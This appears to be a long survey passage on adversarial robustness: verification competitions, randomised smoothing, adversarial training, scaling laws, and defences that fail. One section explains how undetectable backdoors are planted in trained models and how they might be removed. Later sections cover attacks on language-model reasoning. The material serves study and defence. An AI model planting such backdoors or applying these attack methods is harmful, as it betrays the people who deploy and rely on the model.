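These figures exclude the 12% of MNIST images and 16% of CIFAR-10 images for which the solver did not find the exact distance. The fast methods may do worse on those. The networks were also tiny and were not designed to mislead attacks.

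Still, the experiment shows how little protection NP-hardness gives. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, and the proof uses networks built to encode logic puzzles. Trained networks are instead shaped by gradient descent, and an attacker can usually follow the same gradients to a wrong label. The attacker also doesn't need to find the smallest possible change or succeed on every picture.

Even networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles can be easy to certify or attack at moderate sizes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 100 such networks, whose puzzles have up to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Four programs gave the right answer for all 100, and a program that only tries inputs, without looking inside the network, found solutions to 49 of the 50 solvable ones.

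### What verifiers can handle

The best verifiers go layer by layer, calculating lower and upper bounds on each unit's value under any permitted change to the picture. If the bounds show that the correct label's score always stays above the others, the picture is safe. The bounds are often too loose to show this, so the verifier then splits the problem into cases.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the output is max(0, x) − x. The first term is between 0 and 1 and the second is between −1 and 1, so simply adding the bounds puts the output between −1 and 2, which doesn't rule out a negative output. A verifier can prove that the output is never negative by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the output is exactly 0, and if x is negative, the output is −x, which is between 0 and 1. In the worst case, each further split doubles the number of cases.

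Research teams have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. The verifier α,β-CROWN won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). It won again in 2026, when it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with Anthropic's AI programming tool Claude Code, came second that year. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results from Ladner and colleagues.

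| Network's purpose | Parameters | Proved safe | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGG16, a standard network) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Tiny photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny photographs (small transformers) | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
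| Traffic signs (weights mostly +1 or −1) | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Katz and colleagues studied these same aircraft networks. Some of their checks took days or never finished, while the time limit in 2026 was about two minutes per check. Difficulty doesn't depend on size alone. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but some of its tasks allow only a single pixel to change. These counts don't measure how robust the networks are, because the people who proposed the tasks often left out the easy pictures.

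Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each of six networks trained to be easier to certify. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the better network labelled 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the verifier certified 35%. With a budget of 2/255, these figures were 84% and 66%. The 35% is about half the share of pictures on which the best networks withstand known attacks. But those are different networks, and training a network to be easy to certify also lowers its accuracy, so the gap doesn't measure how many attacks remain undiscovered.

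Sometimes the verifier limits how many pictures can be certified. At 2/255, widening the network lowered the certified share of pictures from 66% to 60%, but it also raised the share still undecided after 1,000 seconds from 7% to 14%. The wider network might therefore be robust on up to 75% of pictures and the narrower one on up to 73%, so we can't tell which is more robust.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN couldn't decide. Those tasks mostly leave out pictures with known attacks, so a false proof would be hard to catch. The organisers want to eventually require verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

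### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, avoids analysing the network at all. The defender makes the copies by adding bell-curve noise of typical size σ to every pixel. Let p be the probability of the most common label for a noisy copy, and q the probability of the runner-up. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the guarantee that no change with an ℓ2 length below

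R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can alter the result of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a bell-curve value falls below 2.33 standard deviations 99% of the time. With σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and q = 0.01, R is 0.58.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and the cloud moves when the attacker moves the image. With two labels, the best case for the attacker is that all the wrongly labelled points lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. If 1% of the cloud is beyond that boundary, the boundary is 2.33σ from the centre, and the attacker has to move the cloud that far before half of it is on the wrong side. Because this is the attacker's best case, the guarantee holds for every network, however large.

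The defender has to estimate p by sampling, which is the step that takes the most computation. Suppose there are two labels, the network gives all the noisy copies the same one, and the defender wants 99.9% confidence. Then 100 copies guarantee a radius of 1.5σ, and 100,000 copies guarantee 3.8σ. A radius of 6σ would take about seven billion copies. Adding more noise also increases the radius, but the network then has to recognise noisier pictures.

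High dimension makes this much worse for ℓ∞ attacks. A change of 8/255 to every number has an ℓ2 length of 1.7 in a CIFAR-10 picture and 12.2 in a typical ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 numbers. To cover those lengths with 100,000 copies, σ must be at least 0.46 for CIFAR-10 and 3.2 for ImageNet. The range from black to white is only 1, so the ImageNet network would have to recognise photographs under noise three times as large as that, and label every copy the same way. The defender can shrink the photographs to 32 pixels wide first, which lowers the required σ to 0.46 but loses detail. The guarantee cannot be improved without more information about the network or a different kind of noise, because some networks have a flat boundary in the worst place, where the formula is exact.

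### Backdoors that no test can find

So far we have assumed that the trainer is honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate network but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

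A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the network from an honestly trained one. Goldwasser and colleagues built two kinds. One uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company training the network adds a component that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the network gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only submit inputs and see the answers will never find an input on which the backdoored network differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. Someone who inspects the network itself might still notice the extra component.

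The other kind of backdoor stays hidden even from a client who sees all the weights and training data. It works on a simple network that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and trains only the weights that combine them. The company draws random numbers that look ordinary but are all aligned with one secret direction. A small shift in that direction moves every wave by about half its length, so all the waves change sign and the network's answer flips. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, the client would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for ReLU networks with one layer of random units.

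Suppose a training method always produces perfectly robust networks but has an undetectable backdoor of this second kind. A dishonest trainer could then deliver a network in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a robust one. A fast verifier that certified the honest networks would be such a test, so none could exist for that method. Conversely, if a fast verifier does certify the networks that a method produces, a dishonest trainer can't hide a backdoor within the certified budget. That paper leaves open whether deep networks trained in the usual way can have backdoors of this kind.

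The trainer needs a lot of control to plant such a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a network only through the labels of some training examples. If training on those examples teaches the network to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the network can't learn it either. The constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this dilemma because the trainer chooses the random numbers or edits the network directly. But the defender in Kaneko's theorem needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get.

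### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. If the training method is fixed, the client can supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the company used them, though such proofs take much more computation than the training itself. Training the network further is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to make signature backdoors survive it. Randomised smoothing works if the client knows how large the company's secret changes to an input can be, since the noise ruins the signature hidden there. But a company that knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to use larger changes, and the noise needed to stop those may make the network useless.

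*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to remove some backdoors using only the network's answers. The method relies on random self-reducibility, which means that the correct answer for any input can be computed from the correct answers for random inputs.

A simple example is a task in which the inputs are strings of bits and the label is 1 if a certain set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. To label a suspicious string x, the client picks a random string r and makes a third string by flipping the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The client then runs the network on r and the third string, and labels x as 0 if the two outputs agree and 1 if they differ. Each of these two strings is random when taken alone, so whoever prepared x cannot steer either one toward inputs that the network gets wrong. If the network is wrong on 1% of all strings,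 this answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and a majority vote over several choices of r makes errors very rare.

The method depends on the true labels, not on the network, so it works however well the trainer hid the backdoor. But it works only for tasks whose labels have such a structure. No such rule is known for photographs, since the labels of random images don't help determine whether a particular picture shows a cat.

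## Does ordinary training lead to vulnerable networks?

Even when a robust classifier exists and is easy to find, ordinary training may miss it. Training optimizes only for labelling the training examples correctly, and many networks do that equally well. Which of these networks training produces depends on the random initial weights and the path that gradient descent takes. Theorists have shown in simple cases that both can bias training toward vulnerable networks.

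### Random weights

Daniely and Schacham studied ReLU networks whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution (*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, 2020). The answers of such a network are neither right nor wrong, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the answer.

Suppose a network takes 784 numbers, each about 1 in size, passes them through one layer of ReLUs and classifies them by the sign of its output. A unit with n inputs has weights of typical size 1/√n, which is a standard choice.

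1. Each ReLU receives a sum of 784 terms of size about 1/28. Their signs are random, so they mostly cancel, and the sum is typically about 1 in size.
2. About half the ReLUs output 0. The network adds up the others with random weights, which gives an output of typical size 0.7.
3. The gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input, also has a length of about 0.7. Moving the input a distance of 1 in the best direction therefore changes the output by about 0.7.
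4. A move of length about 1 is typically enough to bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. The input itself has length √784 = 28.

Random terms mostly cancel but the attacker's changes add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers. Adding more layers shrinks the output and the gradient by the same factor, so the distance to an adversarial example stays about the same.

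ReLUs switch on and off as the input moves, which changes the gradient. Daniely and Schacham proved that if each layer is much narrower than the one before, too few ReLUs switch to change the gradient much. Under this condition, following the gradient from an input x with d numbers for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor, flips the answer of almost every random network. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) replaced the narrowing condition with a much weaker one by proving that these networks are close to linear in a fairly large region around an input.

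These results don't depend on how the inputs are distributed, so they apply even to tasks that have a robust classifier. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks to tell even digits from odd ones, using images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they attacked, they found an adversarial example within a distance of a few units. Their theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they were no longer random and had hidden layers of equal width.

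### Convolutional networks

Many image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Each position holds several numbers, called channels, such as the amounts of red, green and blue.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a short proof that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples too. The simplest version covers networks whose output changes sign when the input does. The proof treats the channels at each position as a point in space and rotates all these points in the same way. This rotation doesn't change the probability of any given response from a random first layer, so we can fix the network and rotate the input at random instead of drawing a random network. Exactly half of the rotated inputs get each answer, because each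 has an opposite that gets the other answer. By concentration of measure, nearly every rotated input is close to one with the other answer.

This proof needs only the first layer to be random. A separate theorem covers ReLU networks with a fixed number of random layers. Neither theorem limits the width of the layers, but they don't show how to find the adversarial example.

Daniely and Mehalel (February 2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%. The step is also shorter than the changes in the earlier theorems. Suppose an input has 4,096 positions with 64 channels each, or 262,144 numbers in all. Ignoring constants, Daniely's earlier bound on the change is 1/8 of the input's length in the worst case and 1/64 for a typical input, while the new bound is 1/512, or one over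 the square root of 262,144. This is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier usually withstands much shorter changes.

Daniely and Mehalel assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the number of channels doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next. They also require a smooth activation, which rules out the ReLU itself but allows smooth versions of it. They expect the result to hold for ReLUs too. A more serious limitation is that the number of input channels has to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. A colour photograph has only three channels, which is probably too few.

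### Why training can prefer the fragile network

Training changes the weights, so a network that starts out fragile might not stay fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that some networks remain fragile after training.

One of their examples has as many training inputs as dimensions, say 10,000. Each input is 100 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others, and no two inputs use the same coordinate. Half of them have the label +1 and half −1. A network with one ReLU per coordinate can label all of them correctly if it adds the ReLUs for positive examples and subtracts the rest. Here are two ways to set the weights, where xⱼ is the value of coordinate j:

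- Robust: each ReLU computes max(0, xⱼ/50 − 1).
- Fragile: each ReLU computes max(0, xⱼ/100).

Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on the training examples. In the robust one, each ReLU stays at 0 until its coordinate exceeds 50, so no change of ℓ2 length below 50 can change the classification. In the fragile one, any increase in a coordinate raises the output of its ReLU. An attacker can take a positive example and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to negative examples. Each of those ReLUs then subtracts 0.0004, which together lowers the network's output by 2, from +1 to −1. The ℓ2 length of this change is 2.8.

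Training tends to favour smaller weights, and the fragile network's squared weights sum to about 10,000, compared with about 20,000 for the robust one. Even after a network labels every training example correctly, larger outputs still lower the usual measures of error, so training keeps increasing the weights. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that, if the training steps are very small, the network approaches, apart from overall scale, one that meets the first-order conditions for having the smallest weights that keep every output at least 1 on the correct side of zero. Minimising the weights in this way puts a linear classifier's boundary as far as possible from the examples, but it can put a ReLU network's boundary close to them.

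The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks. It assumes that the training inputs all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and that neither class is rare. The number of examples m can be at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between any two inputs. This limit is about d/3 if the inputs are exactly at right angles, but only √d, up to a logarithmic factor, if they are random.

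Under these conditions, every network that training converges to is vulnerable, however wide it is. A single change of length about √(d/m), added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, makes the network misclassify every training example. But a two-layer network with at least m ReLUs can label the same examples correctly and withstand changes of length proportional to √d.

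Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random inputs with coin-toss labels, using far more examples than the theorem allows. A single small change still fooled the networks on at least 92% of the training examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 ReLUs made almost no difference.

### Fragility on new inputs

That theorem covers only the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new inputs for data in k clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. Every input in a cluster has the same label. With about k examples, up to a logarithmic factor, a two-layer ReLU network of any width learns to label almost all new inputs correctly. But a single change of length about √(d/k) makes it mislabel almost all of them, even though another two-layer network withstands changes of length √d/8.

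For example, suppose d is 1,000,000 and the clusters are tight, with noise of 0.001 in each coordinate. If the centres are exactly at right angles, the theorem allows up to 1,777 clusters. With that many, trained networks fail at changes of length about 24, ignoring constants, while the robust network withstands changes of length 125. With d = 10,000 and equally tight clusters, the theorem allows only 26 clusters. The corresponding lengths are about 20 and 12.5, so the theorem no longer proves that training does worse than necessary.

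Frei and colleagues report that a nearest-neighbour classifier is both accurate and robust on tight clusters. This task therefore belongs to World 5, where fast robust learning is possible, and the difficulty is specific to gradient training of these networks. *Feature Averaging* (2024) also found that gradient descent on clustered data produces a network about √k times less robust than the best one.

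A different activation may reverse this bias. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) traces the fragility to ReLUs that learn the average direction of all the clusters in a class. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, with centres of length 1 at right angles to one another. A network built from the two average directions fails at input changes of length about 0.1. A network with a modified ReLU and a separate unit for each cluster can withstand changes of up to about 0.7.

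The modified ReLU responds much more weakly unless its weights point in nearly the same direction as the input. At the strength Min and Vidal call p = 3, a unit that points in the average direction of 50 clusters gives only 1/50 of the response an ordinary ReLU would. This encourages each unit to specialise in one cluster. Min and Vidal proved how robust the two kinds of network are, but their claim that training finds these networks is partly a conjecture, supported by their experiments. Two-layer networks with the modified ReLU were also much more robust on real datasets.

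These theorems all concern two-layer networks and data with a very regular structure. Photographs don't come in clusters at right angles, and the networks that classify them are usually much deeper. The theorems also don't cover adversarial training. They do show that ordinary training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists.

### Networks of fixed size

In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) prove that for some tasks, stable and accurate networks exist, but no method of training a fixed architecture can produce them.

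In a simple version of the construction, each input has two coordinates. The first takes the values 2/3, 2/5, 2/7, 2/9 and so on, and the label alternates between 0 and 1 from each value to the next. The second coordinate is 0 when the label is 0 and a tiny number δ when the label is 1.

A very small network can divide the second coordinate by δ and be right every time. But an attacker can erase δ, which forces the network to use the first coordinate. As that coordinate varies, the output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and the network's size limits how many. One layer of 100 ReLUs gives at most 101. Each piece can switch between the two answers at most once, but the number of switches needed grows with the number of different examples. With enough data, any network of fixed size must therefore be wrong on some attacked inputs.

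For any finite set of examples, a larger network can label every example correctly using only the first coordinate and also withstand small changes to the input. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the network's size has to depend on the data. They claim only that the methodology has to change, not that the problem is unsolvable.

This is a limit on what networks of a given size can represent, so it doesn't show a bias in training. Developers can also choose a larger network when they have more data. The theorem guarantees some failures, but they can be rare. In the construction, inputs beyond about the 12,000th make up only 1% of the distribution. A fixed network with about 24,000 ReLUs can label the first 12,000 correctly from the first coordinate, so its robust risk is at most about 1%. This bound holds only for minute changes, because the closest of those inputs are less than a hundred-millionth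 apart.

### What it means to compute a network

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that for some training sets, no randomised algorithm can compute a good network with a probability above one half. A good network here is one that fits the training data almost as well as any network of the given size can. Computing it means producing its outputs on the training examples, at least approximately. The algorithm has unlimited time and can request as many digits of each input number as it likes, but it never receives the exact numbers.

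Suppose the algorithm has checked the second coordinate of every example to a thousand decimal places and found only zeros. There are two possibilities:

- δ is positive but too small to show up yet. A network of the given size can then fit every label by dividing by δ.
- δ is exactly 0. If there are enough examples, every network of that size is then off by at least ½ on some label.

The correct outputs differ clearly between the two cases, but the algorithm has to stop after a finite number of digits and can't distinguish the cases. Choosing at random gives the right answer half the time, and no algorithm can guarantee better odds.

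This matters little in practice. A digital picture is a list of whole numbers that a program can read exactly, so the program can check whether a value is zero. Bastounis and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that computers round numbers such as 1/3, and that rounding errors during a calculation can have the same effect as slightly inaccurate inputs. But a developer would normally be satisfied with a network that fits the rounded data.

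The network that no algorithm can reliably compute is also not the robust one. When δ is positive, every network of the given size that fits the data fails on some example if an attacker removes δ. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether algorithms can compute stable networks in general, but one is easy to build in this example. The developer sorts the examples by their first coordinate and adds enough ReLUs to switch the answer between neighbours with different labels. Approximate values are enough for this.

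## How much robustness does computing power buy in practice?

Adversarial training searches directly for a robust network, but it takes much more computation than ordinary training. Between 2018 and 2024, larger networks and huge numbers of artificial training images helped raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to about 74%.

### What adversarial training costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output for a picture, and one backward pass, which computes how the error would change with each weight or pixel. If the trainer first attacks the picture in k steps, each step adds another forward and backward pass, so the update takes about k + 1 pairs. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 has k = 10, so each update takes about 11 pairs.

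The true cost is a little lower, because some backward passes are cheaper than others. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the 2024 study of CIFAR-10, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues counted the computation in units of one forward pass:

- An ordinary update takes 3 units, 1 for the forward pass and 2 for the backward pass.
- Each attack step takes only 2 units, because its backward pass covers the pixels but not the weights. Ten steps take 20.
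- The attack also needs the network's output for the original picture, which takes 1.
- The final update uses both the original and the attacked picture, which takes 2 units for the forward passes and 4 for the backward pass.

The total is 27 units, or nine times the cost of an ordinary update.

Developers can avoid much of this extra computation. A 2019 method called YOPO runs most of the attack's passes through only the first layer of the network. According to RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, YOPO reached 44.83% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Full adversarial training of the same architecture had reached 44.04% in 2018.

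Most of the growth in computation has come from larger networks and more data. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million pictures, 10,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's training set contains. Training it took about 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations by their formula.

### The record so far

RobustBench tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the network's lowest accuracy under any known attack. The table shows how the best score on this second measure has changed for CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For comparison, a network with ordinary training classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none under attack.

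| Year | Main addition | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Training on multi-step attacks | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | New ways of varying the training pictures | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures, larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

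Progress on this list has since stopped. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 network first, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that RobustBench contains nothing newer than 2024. Some networks outside the list may be slightly better. For example, a 2025 transformer scored 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% without an attack.

On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ budget is smaller, 4/255. A standard 50-layer network trained for robustness in 2019 gets about 29% of pictures right under AutoAttack and 63% without an attack. The best network in Bunzel's data, from 2024, gets 62.12% right under AutoAttack and 78.80% without an attack. However, *VanillaBench* covers only RobustBench entries, and nearly all of its ImageNet networks used no extra training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with a billion-parameter network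 and a dataset of about a billion images.

These networks are still less accurate on ordinary pictures than undefended ones. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary networks with the same architecture and found average accuracy gaps of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the gap was 14 points. The best ordinary networks of any architecture reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

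In the table, accuracy with and without an attack rose together, so better training can improve both. This fits Yang and colleagues' view that training methods cause much of the loss in accuracy. It doesn't show that the loss will disappear, because ordinary networks also improve with more data.

### Why so many defences failed

The figures in the table are upper bounds, since a better attack could lower any of them. For many other published defences, the first reported figures turned out to be far too high. RobustBench lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy is now below 1.5%, including one at 0.00%.

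When a defence looks more robust than it is, the reason is often that it makes the gradient unreliable for the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. One defence from 2020 keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which values are largest, so the output changes abruptly, and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. An attack that follows the gradient then fails to find the adversarial examples, and the network looks robust.

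But an attacker doesn't need the gradient. One attack in AutoAttack makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. AutoAttack with its normal settings left the defence with a robust accuracy of 18.50%. Restarting the random attack 30 times, together with one gradient attack, reduced this to 7.40%.

Other defences add random noise to the picture or process it in many stages. An attacker can average the gradient over many random runs, or replace a stage that has no useful gradient with a smooth approximation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested such attacks on nine recent defences in 2018. Seven of them relied on making the gradient hard to use, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

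Defenses can still set false records by spoiling the gradients that attacks use. MeanSparse, from 2024, is an add-on for networks that have already had adversarial training. It removes small variations in the network's internal values, on the theory that attacks depend on them. With MeanSparse, the best CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which looked like a new record. An attack that approximated the add-on's gradient reduced this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% the network scored without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and, according to RobustBench, on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%.

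*VanillaBench* ranks networks by AutoAttack alone, so it still puts MeanSparse first on CIFAR-10. Its top ImageNet network also uses MeanSparse, so the 62.12% above may be too high.

Even a standard set of strong attacks can therefore miss a particular defence's hidden weaknesses. Trusting a robustness figure is risky if only the inventors have attacked the defence. They may not try as hard to break it as an opponent would, and Tramèr and colleagues found that even those who do try often choose the wrong attack.

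The evidence for plain adversarial training is much more stable. For about ten such networks from 2020 and 2021, RobustBench also gives results from a stronger combination of attacks than AutoAttack alone. The extra attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. These results don't rule out a better attack, but these networks have no obvious mechanism that would make their gradients less useful to an attacker, and years of new attacks have barely changed their scores.

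A certificate can limit how far future attacks could lower a particular network's measured robustness. One network on the list, from 2020, gets 32.64% of pictures right under AutoAttack, and its developers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so no future attack can lower the figure by more than 0.4 points. But the network's accuracy without an attack is only 44.73%, and the networks at the top of the list have no comparable guarantee.

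### How robustness grows with scale

To predict how far more computation could raise robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They used several image generators of different quality. For a generator whose pictures are as good as real ones, they fitted the law

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

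where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. L is a measure of error that combines mistakes on original and attacked pictures. They found that robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75L.

For a network the size of their best one, with N = 366 million parameters and D = 500 million pictures, the first two terms are about 0.06 and 0.10, so L is 0.64 and the predicted robust accuracy is 78%. Halving both terms takes 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many pictures, or about 370 times the computation, and raises the predicted accuracy to 84%. Another 370-fold increase in computation adds only three more points. The constant 0.48 doesn't shrink as N and D grow, so it limits robust accuracy to about 90%.

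With the best generators available in 2024, the constant rises to about 0.56, which lowers the predicted plateau to about 84%. With this constant, the formula predicts roughly 74% for the best network, which achieved 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people get about 90% of the attacked pictures right. Matching that accuracy with their method would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect training data. That is roughly 700 million times the computation used for their best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

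This estimate extends the law almost nine powers of ten beyond the largest training run, so it could be wrong by a lot. A different formula that fitted the same results gave a constant of 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. The law also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and better designs could change the exponents or the constant. Such choices made a difference in the same study, where a network with less than a third as many parameters as the previous record holder scored about one point higher with the same computation, because it trained on more pictures.

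The fitted plateau therefore only weakly supports the study's claim that perfect robustness on this benchmark is impossible. It does show that making further progress by scaling up 2024 methods alone would take a very large amount of computing power.

Newer studies also find that scale helps, but they measure different things. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, from 2025, found that ten times as much training data lowers the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a network ten times as large lowers it by about 13.4%. Those attacks had no access to the network's internals, so we can infer little from these figures about worst-case ℓ∞ attacks. Some networks trained on carefully selected pictures also did better than others trained on far larger, less selective collections.

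Attackers can use more computation too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, also from 2025, found that attacks gained more from extra computation than adversarial training did for every model it studied. But the trend suggested that defenders might have the advantage in the long run if the models they train are large enough.

### Pictures that fool people too

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the pictures themselves caused the plateau. Their best network mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 model tried to label those 2,629, and the people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the original versions.

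The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, and in 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Some of these pictures clearly showed the wrong animal, such as a horse that the attack had turned into something like a dog. In the rest, it was hard to see any object.

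Excluding the 727 invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The usual benchmark therefore overstates the remaining problem, but about a fifth of the valid pictures still fool the network.

The 90% estimate for people assumes they would correctly label every attacked picture that the network got right. It also doesn't measure people's white-box robustness, because the attack targeted the network's weaknesses rather than theirs. People also mislabeled some of the original pictures, which are tiny and blurry, so the attack didn't cause all their errors.

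If attacks on a robust network sometimes fool people in the same way, the network may have learned to recognize images more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) found limits to this similarity in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two of four robust ImageNet networks labeled differently with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for a share of the 1,008 pictures.

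Each of the four networks agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average has to be 50%, because when two networks choose opposite labels, exactly one of them agrees with any given person. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing the networks, and none of the four did clearly better than the others.

A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that weren't involved in making the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These networks classify some pictures as people do, but resistance to small changes doesn't guarantee that their boundaries between categories match people's.

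### Computation at answer time

A defender can also spend more computation after an input arrives. For image classifiers, the usual approach is to adjust the picture or the network before answering, for example by searching for a nearby picture that looks more natural. In 2022, Francesco Croce and colleagues tested several of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. None was significantly more robust than a good network with fixed weights, and some made the underlying network weaker and slower. RobustBench doesn't accept defences that run such a search or use randomness, because they often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

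Results for language models have been more encouraging. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the developer can let them write more. In 2025, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini against a variety of attacks. More reasoning generally made the attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero, even though the models had no adversarial training for the tasks. There were exceptions, and the researchers also found attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2026) gives theoretical support by proving that extra computation at answer time can help on some artificial tasks.

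An attack on a language model is often a misleading instruction, which the model can detect by checking it against its original task. The CIFAR-10 attacks make small changes to thousands of pixels and contain no such instruction, so it is less clear how further reasoning would help.

Later in 2025, Tong Wu and colleagues found that smaller models with public weights also benefit from longer reasoning, provided that the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. If the steps are exposed, more reasoning makes the model less secure, because the attack succeeds if any step contains harmful or secret text. For example, if each step independently had a 0.1% chance of revealing a secret, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

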